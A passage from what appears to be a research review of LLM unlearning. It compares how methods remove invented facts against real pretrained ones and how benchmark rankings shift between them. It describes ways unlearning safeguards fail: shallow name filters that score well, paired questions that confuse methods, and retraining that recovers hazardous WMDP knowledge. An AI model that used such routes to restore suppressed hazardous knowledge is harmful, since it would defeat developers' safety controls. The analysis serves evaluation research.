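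### Links to other knowledge

Facts that never appear in the same passage can still be linked, because one implies the other or both belong to the same subject. Chew and colleagues argue that injected facts are easier to remove because they lack such links to what the model already knows, but there is little evidence on invented facts.

Comparing Eval-DU+ with TOFU+ is a weak test of whether links among invented facts make them harder to remove selectively. In Eval-DU+, if Richard Perry is the father of both Reid and Reed, then they are siblings, so a model might reconstruct a deleted relation from those that remain. TOFU+ has far fewer such links. When the model learned each fact separately, removal was no less selective on Eval-DU+ than on TOFU+, with areas on Llama of 0.62 for Eval-DU+ and 0.59 for TOFU+. The datasets also differ in format and in how Wu and colleagues score an answer,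 so the comparison can't rule out an effect. A proper test would keep the sentences alike and change only whether the family relations imply one another.

UNLamb separately tests real facts that share a subject or an answer with a fact in the forget set. After NPO removed popular facts from Llama, the score for facts with the same subject fell by 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the whole retain set. The score for facts with the same answer fell by about 0.16, no more than average. After NPO removed rare facts, the score for same-subject facts fell by only 0.03, slightly less than the 0.05 for the whole retain set. Removing popular facts may therefore do more damage because they are linked to other facts about the same subject, but NPO had also removed far more of the popular facts than of the rare ones.

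In UNLamb, popularity is a property of the subject, so nearly all the facts about one subject should fall on the same side of the cut-off. Many of the facts treated as related in the same-subject test may therefore be about different things that share a name.

The best evidence that links matter comes from the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, but its target was a whole field of real knowledge. A more direct test of the claim about benchmarks would connect an invented author to real people and places while keeping the number of exposures the same.

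### Invented facts planted in pretraining

The survey by Qiu and colleagues includes no benchmark for one cell of the two-by-two table, invented facts learned in pretraining. An experimenter can fill that cell by planting invented facts in a pretraining corpus. Comparing them with the same facts taught by fine-tuning varies only the training stage. If they are instead compared with real facts from the same corpus, the only differences are whether the content is invented and any properties that accompany this.

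In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built models that make such comparisons possible. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English text. One model in each pair trained on the plain corpus, and the other on the same corpus with extra texts inserted, including biographies of invented people such as Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix in 1968. They inserted each biography 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. Together, the inserted texts made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

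The randomisation removes several problems with the earlier comparisons. People who appeared 256 times don't differ systematically from people who appeared once, in the way that celebrities differ from obscure novelists. The biographies that appeared zero times can be used to measure how well a model guesses. The plain model in each pair can serve as a retrained reference model for removing all the inserted texts, and benchmarks such as RWKU can't provide such a model. It isn't an exact reference for removing Sloan alone, because it also lacks everyone else's biographies.

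Wei and colleagues present the inserted biographies as a demanding test for unlearning, and they use a known number of copies of each to control for how strongly the model has memorised it. To test the effect of training stage, an experimenter could fine-tune the plain model on Sloan's biography until it recalls her as well as the other model does, then apply the same unlearning method to both. Both models would then have learned the same invented facts from the same text, and would start with equal accuracy. Recency would still differ, because the fine-tuned model would have learned about Sloan last.

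Six more models, each with 1 billion parameters, provide evidence about the effect of recency. Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during a particular half or quarter of each model's pretraining. The model trained on the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of pretraining, while the one trained on them only in the last quarter had memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. Fading without further exposure is therefore not limited to fine-tuning, and the timing of a fact matters even within pretraining.

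The timing results suggest another reason why pretrained targets look durable. RWKU keeps only questions that a model answers correctly at the end of its training, so the model has already retained those facts through much training on other text. It probably retained facts about King because they kept recurring. TOFU does not select for retained facts in this way before unlearning begins. An experimenter could make the two kinds of target more alike by injecting many invented facts, training the model on unrelated text for a long time, and then using only the facts it still recalls as targets.

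Two other findings concern how exposure and wording affect memorisation, not removal. The same number of copies left a weaker memory in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion, so a count of exposures means little without the size of the corpus. Wei and colleagues also pretrained models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. At high numbers of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at recalling details from a person's name alone. Varied wording thus gave the model more flexible access to facts learned in pretraining. Unlike the fine-tuning experiments on paraphrases, this comparison held the number of exposures fixed.

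| Property | Study | Direction of effect | Remaining confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures, invented facts | Krishnan and colleagues, small GPT-2 models | More exposures make removal less complete, except with refusal training | Frequent people also appear in more wordings |
| Exposures, real facts | Krishnan and colleagues, OLMo-7B | Frequent facts are harder to remove for the same loss of other abilities | Links to other knowledge; counts of exact strings |
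| Popularity, real facts | Borisiuk and colleagues, UNLamb | Mixed on Llama; popular facts harder on Gemma | Models knew popular facts better before fine-tuning |
| Wordings of the targets | Wu and colleagues | More wordings make selective removal harder | Three times as many exposures |
| Wordings of all facts | Wu and colleagues | More wordings make removal slightly easier or leave it unchanged | Three times as many exposures; higher starting scores |
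| Sharing a passage | Wu and colleagues | Mixed passages make selective removal much harder | Unlearning texts differ more from the training text |
| Links to a subject | Borisiuk and colleagues, UNLamb | More damage to related facts for popular targets under NPO | More forgetting of popular targets; subjects with shared names |
| Timing within pretraining | Wei and colleagues | Later facts are better memorised | Measures memory before unlearning, not ease of removal |
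| Invention | None of these studies isolates it | Unknown; a direct effect is unlikely | Prior exposure and links change with it |

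## Whether success on invented facts carries over to real ones

Suppose a paper reports that a new method removed the invented author Carmen Montenegro from a model. A developer who needs to remove Stephen King might expect the method to work about as well on him, with as little damage to other knowledge. A more cautious developer would expect every method to do worse on King, but would still choose the one that did best on Montenegro. Either might also conclude that the method erases knowledge rather than hiding it. How well a method works, which method works best and whether the knowledge is erased are separate questions, and a benchmark can be reliable for one but not another.

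Much of the field relies on a few benchmarks. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 31% used TOFU or the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP. *ICCU* (2026) still uses the same two to test a new method.

### The level of success

Chew and colleagues suggest comparing the two kinds of target by how much other knowledge a model loses at a given level of forgetting. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* has figures that come close to such a comparison. The researchers removed knowledge of 30 real people, one at a time, from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then did the same with TOFU authors after fine-tuning the models on 20 of them. The tests count only facts that the model got right beforehand, so accuracy always starts at 100%. The researchers chose the length of the run separately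 for each person.

The paper's own method prompts the model to list facts about the person and write descriptions of them, then applies gradient ascent or NPO to both. It repeats the listing during unlearning to catch facts that remain. The table gives accuracy on people's attributes, such as birthplace, and the change in the average score on seven general benchmarks.

| | Target's attributes: real | Target's attributes: invented | Other people's attributes: real | Other people's attributes: invented | General ability: real | General ability: invented |
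|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B** | | | | | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 67.9 | −17.2 | −2.6 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 5.4 | 31.4 | 61.3 | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Own method, gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 84.0 | 69.4 | −3.1 | −1.1 |
| Own method, NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 84.5 | 83.5 | −2.3 | +0.3 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 4.1 | −14.6 | −9.0 |
| NPO | 19.8 | 2.3 | 61.1 | 17.4 | −4.9 | −2.7 |
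| Own method, gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 61.1 | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Own method, NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.8 | 70.2 | −2.2 | −0.2 |

Removing facts about real people reduced general ability more than removing facts about invented ones, with all four methods on both models. A developer who relied on the TOFU result for gradient ascent on Mistral would expect to lose 2.6 points but would lose 17.2.

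Part of this gap probably comes from the unlearning text. Gradient ascent and NPO used a whole Wikipedia article for each real person but only short passages for each invented one. The paper's own method uses text that the model writes about both real and invented people, and with it the gap shrinks to between 2.0 and 2.6 points, which is small but always in the same direction.

Damage to knowledge about other people doesn't follow this pattern. On Llama, every method harmed it more when the target was invented. On Mistral, gradient ascent and NPO harmed it more when the target was real, while the paper's own method did the opposite. The other people apparently came from the same dataset as the target, so this partly repeats Ma and colleagues' finding that recently taught facts are easy to damage. Testing on TOFU can therefore understate a method's damage to general ability and, on the same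 model, overstate its damage to related knowledge.

TOFU also gives the unlearning method a complete forget set. For real people, the paper's own method listed only 38% of the attributes that Mistral knew and 43% of those that Llama knew. Asking about one type of relation at a time raised both figures to nearly 90%. With these fuller lists, gradient ascent did less damage to what the models knew about other people, and accuracy on those people's attributes rose from 84.0 to 89.1 on Mistral and from 70.3 to 85.7 on Llama.

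### The ranking of methods

The methods in that experiment ranked in a fairly stable order by how much the model kept about other people. The two versions of the paper's own method came first and second for both real and invented targets, on both models. NPO beat gradient ascent for both kinds of target on Llama, but on Mistral it won for real people and lost for invented ones. However, the experiment compared only four methods, and two of them were versions of the same one.

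*Editing as Unlearning* covers more methods and finds larger changes. It tests unlearning by knowledge editing, which replaces a model's answer with a different one, here a refusal. ROME changes weights in a layer that it identifies as holding the fact. AlphaEdit is similar but restricts the change to directions that should not affect other knowledge. GRACE and WISE store edits in an added memory.

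The pretrained targets are 40 questions from TOFU's sets on real authors and world facts. The injected targets are 20 questions from PISTOL, a benchmark of invented sales and employment contracts. The score is the ROUGE score on the retain set plus 1 minus the ROUGE score on the forget set. A perfect result is 2 for the contracts but only a little over 1.8 for the real facts, because the models' ROUGE scores on those started at 0.82 and 0.86. A model that has forgotten nothing, or can no longer answer anything, scores about 1. The table gives ranks in brackets and leaves out MEMIT, an editing method with no results on Mistral.

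| | Llama-2-7B: real facts | Llama-2-7B: invented contracts | Mistral-7B: real facts | Mistral-7B: invented contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 (1) | 1.20 (5) | 1.40 (2=) | 1.07 (5) |
| WISE | 1.48 (2) | 1.26 (4) | 1.08 (4) | 1.31 (3) |
| Gradient difference | 1.32 (3) | 1.55 (2) | 1.52 (1) | 1.54 (1) |
| GRACE | 1.17 (4) | 1.00 (7=) | 0.89 (8) | 1.00 (7) |
| Preference training on refusals | 1.09 (5) | 1.68 (1) | 1.40 (2=) | 1.06 (6) |
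| ROME | 1.03 (6) | 1.00 (7=) | 1.00 (5=) | 0.98 (8) |
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 (7=) | 1.53 (3) | 1.00 (5=) | 1.49 (2) |
| KL-regularised ascent | 1.00 (7=) | 1.16 (6) | 1.00 (5=) | 1.26 (4) |

On Llama, the best method for the contracts and the best method for real facts each came fifth on the other set. Gradient ascent did well on the contracts with both models but left neither able to answer any questions about real facts. Only gradient difference ranked near the top on both sets with both models.

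A rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The correlation between the methods' rankings on real facts and on contracts is 0.11 on Llama and 0.45 on Mistral. The correlation between their rankings on the two models is 0.54 for real facts and 0.61 for contracts. Changing the kind of target therefore changed the order of the methods somewhat more than changing the model did, but with eight methods and several ties, the difference could easily be chance. The two sets of targets also differ in subject and size, so the training stage may not be the cause.

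The paper concludes that AlphaEdit and WISE are strong baselines, especially for pretrained knowledge, and suggests this is because editing was designed to alter such knowledge. The Llama results support this conclusion much better than the Mistral results, where WISE cut the retain score for real facts to 0.13. The paper's bar charts compare real facts on Llama with contracts on Mistral, so both the model and the target differ. Chew and colleagues also found that MANU no longer outperformed gradient difference on real targets, though under different test conditions.

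Rankings of unlearning methods can change just as much when the target stays the same. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, giving each method 27 tuning runs. They scored forgetting, utility and privacy. A method does well on privacy if attacks designed to detect training data do about as well on the unlearned model as on the retrained reference model. SimNPO came first (0.53) and gradient difference last (0.009) when they combined all three scores, but gradient difference came first (0.87) when they left out privacy.

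The reference model's scores are a reason to distrust the ranking that leaves out privacy. Its forgetting score is 0.31, because a model that never saw the facts still gets some credit for knowing them, and the harmonic mean of its forgetting and utility scores is only 0.47. Gradient difference beats it on that measure by forgetting too much, with a forgetting score of 0.97, even though the method is supposed to imitate the reference model. Dorna and colleagues also chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, reasoning that a developer would have no reference model to tune against. This encouraged the excessive forgetting that lowers the privacy score, so gradient difference may not deserve its last place in the ranking that includes privacy either.

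RWKU and similar benchmarks have no reference model, so they can't calculate this privacy score. They rank methods by forgetting and retention instead, and that kind of ranking favoured overshooting on TOFU. If gradient difference looks better on real people than on invented ones, the scoring may be the reason.

### The verdict of removal

In Deeb and Roger's retraining test, gradient difference removed the invented birthdays but not the pretrained facts. A method that removes injected facts therefore may not remove real ones. Scores on TOFU often don't show that a method has removed even the facts about TOFU's fictitious authors.

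Thaker and colleagues showed this with a filter that leaves the model unchanged. If a question or answer contains the full name of an author in the forget set, the filter replaces the answer with a refusal. It blocked every question in the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% of those in the largest, without blocking any retain-set answers. The filter would fail TOFU's forget quality test, because the reference model doesn't refuse, but it would score almost perfectly on a count of refusals and correct answers. It works because almost every question-answer pair in TOFU contains the author's full name. It would do much worse on RWKU, where some questions describe King without naming him.

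They also joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. The reference model makes up an answer to the question about the forgotten author and answers the other correctly. A model trained on refusals declined to answer either question. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise questions about the forget set, answered both correctly in one example, including the one whose answer it was supposed to suppress. More often, pairing made the two methods refuse both questions, which sharply lowered their scores on retained authors. Gradient ascent scored lower than both methods on single questions but was hardly affected by pairing.

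Benchmarks of pretrained knowledge have similar weaknesses. Thaker and colleagues took harmless multiple-choice questions used to check retention alongside WMDP and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2". The original model generally did slightly better after the change, since an irrelevant option is easy to rule out. After unlearning with RMU, overall accuracy fell by 28%. Methods can also exploit accidental features of a benchmark. ECO learned to tell harmless questions from hazardous ones by the word "college" in an automatically added heading. Without the heading, its accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing.

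To test the measures, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on data that included the facts about 20 TOFU authors and 30 on data that did not, varying the wording, format and learning rate. They then checked how well each measure separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They also took unlearned models that passed a given measure, trained them again on the forget set, and compared how fast their scores rose with how fast the reference model's did. On this second test, 0.5 means that the unlearned model regained the facts twice as fast as the reference model learned them. The last column shows whether the measure still gave the same reading after the weights were stored at 4-bit precision.

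| Measure | Detects the facts | Withstands retraining | Withstands lower precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Training-data detection (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model needs to be given before it completes the rest correctly, did best overall. The truth ratio, slightly redefined for this test, was best at detecting facts that a model had learned in the ordinary way. But many unlearned models that passed it regained the facts much faster than the reference model learned them. A good truth ratio is therefore weak evidence that a method has removed anything, even when the facts are invented.

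All these results come from one small model and one set of injected facts. Nobody can repeat the detection test for King, because it needs models trained in the same way but without text about him. Researchers who use extraction strength or ROUGE on pretrained facts rely on checks made with injected ones, so it is unclear whether the measures, as well as the methods, carry over to real facts.

TOFU can also make removal look worse than it was, because its forget and retain sets overlap. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports that fine-tuning Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU improved its performance on TOFU questions it had not seen. A higher score after retraining therefore does not always mean that knowledge survived.

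### The case for injected facts

TOFU's designers have accepted much of this criticism. Three of them co-wrote *OpenUnlearning*, which replaces TOFU's original questions with paraphrases, adds attacks that detect training data, and provides newer Llama models to start from. *OpenUnlearning* acknowledges that critics have called the existing benchmarks weak measures of progress, and that the benchmarks' setups may not reflect how models really learn and unlearn. It calls for benchmarks that are more realistic but still controlled. Neither it nor the original TOFU paper claims that TOFU scores predict results on pretrained facts, and the TOFU paper warned that it left many situations out. Thaker and colleagues observe that most papers using these benchmarks ignore such warnings.

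They also think the field may benefit from concentrating on fine-tuning data, as TOFU does, because researchers can then retrain the model and compare. Deeb and Roger instead recommend testing on pretrained facts, because results on injected ones may be too optimistic. Fine-tuning data suits researchers checking whether a measure or method works as claimed, since they need a reference model. Developers who want to know whether it will work on King need to test it on similar targets.

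Injected facts can also serve as a quick first test, which can reasonably screen out crude failures, such as a method that reduces the model to gibberish, but a strict test could discard methods that work better on pretrained facts. AlphaEdit would have failed such a test on Llama, where removing some contracts cut the score on the others to 0.25, yet it was the best method there for real facts. On Zephyr, KUnBR left more of the invented birthdays recoverable than of the real dates.

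### Matching the test to the request

The strongest argument for testing on injected facts is that some deletion requests concern such facts. A bank might fine-tune a model on customer records and later have to delete one customer's data. The bank has the exact text, knows how often the model saw it, and can try out a deletion by building a reference model for a few customers. PISTOL's contracts probably resemble the bank's records more closely than TOFU's biographies do. Success on such a test is evidence that, for this model and fine-tuning method, the result is hard to distinguish from a model that never saw the records. The test doesn't cover anything the model learned about the customer in pretraining.

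The bank may not need approximate unlearning. Qiu and colleagues describe methods that split the fine-tuning data into parts and save checkpoints during training, so that deleting data only requires retraining from a checkpoint saved before that data was used. This guarantees that the final model was never trained on the deleted records, but the bank has to set up the method before training.

When a celebrity asks for removal, the facts come from pretraining, and *PULSE* points out that TOFU, MUSE and MLLMU-Bench don't test this case. Results on RWKU can support the claim that a model has stopped answering many kinds of questions about famous people, and they measure the damage to neighbouring facts, but they can't show that the model behaves as if it had never read about those people. Thaker and colleagues note that the facts to forget and the neighbouring facts may depend on each other,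 in which case no method could score perfectly on both. Neither TOFU nor RWKU fits well for a private individual who appears on only one or two web pages. The biographies that Wei and colleagues inserted into a pretraining corpus at known frequencies are a closer match.

A copyright holder may care more about a book's wording than about its plot. In MUSE, the adapted Harry Potter method removed most of the exact text but little of the knowledge. It therefore failed to make the model forget the books, but it might have satisfied a publisher who wanted to stop copying. MUSE supports such claims about books added by fine-tuning. A model pretrained on a book was probably also trained on quotations, reviews and summaries of it, so the developer should test whether the model can continue widely quoted passages.

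Hazardous knowledge is the target least like TOFU's invented authors. The developer wants the model to be unable to help with a weapon, regardless of which documents taught it to. Matching a model retrained without particular documents is therefore the wrong goal, because that model might still work out the answers from the rest. Thaker and colleagues would call this censorship or alignment and keep the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data. The relevant test is whether someone with the weights can recover the knowledge by further training, and success at removing invented authors is almost no evidence that a method would pass it. The methods that Deeb and Roger tried did badly on this test with WMDP questions.

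### What a paper should report

Readers can judge how far a result carries over only if they know what the method removed and how the model learned it. Papers on either kind of target should report at least the following.

- The origin of the target: whether it is real or invented, when the model learned it, and what the model could already answer before any fine-tuning.
- Accuracy on the target just before unlearning, together with the score of a model that doesn't know the facts. Without the second figure, nobody can tell whether a method stopped too early or too late.
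- The number of exposures and wordings, and any training that came afterwards. For pretrained facts, an estimate from an open corpus such as OLMo's is better than nothing.
- The text used for unlearning, the weights that were trained, and the scores used to choose the settings. Comparisons between injected and pretrained facts need separate tuning and an equal level of forgetting.
- Damage to closely related facts and to general ability as separate numbers, since the two can move in opposite directions.
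- A recovery test on pretrained facts, in which some removed facts are used for retraining and others are held back. A paper that tests only injected facts should limit its claims to them.
- The kind of attacker the method is meant to stop. Thaker and colleagues distinguish someone who asks ordinary questions from someone who can download and retrain the weights, and also ask whether an attacker can still get an older copy of the model to compare.

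Adding a set of pretrained facts to an experiment need not take much time or memory at small scale. Dorna and colleagues report that a TOFU experiment on their 1-billion-parameter model takes about 15 minutes and uses 20 GB of graphics memory. It is harder to find facts that such a small model learned well enough in pretraining to serve as unlearning targets.
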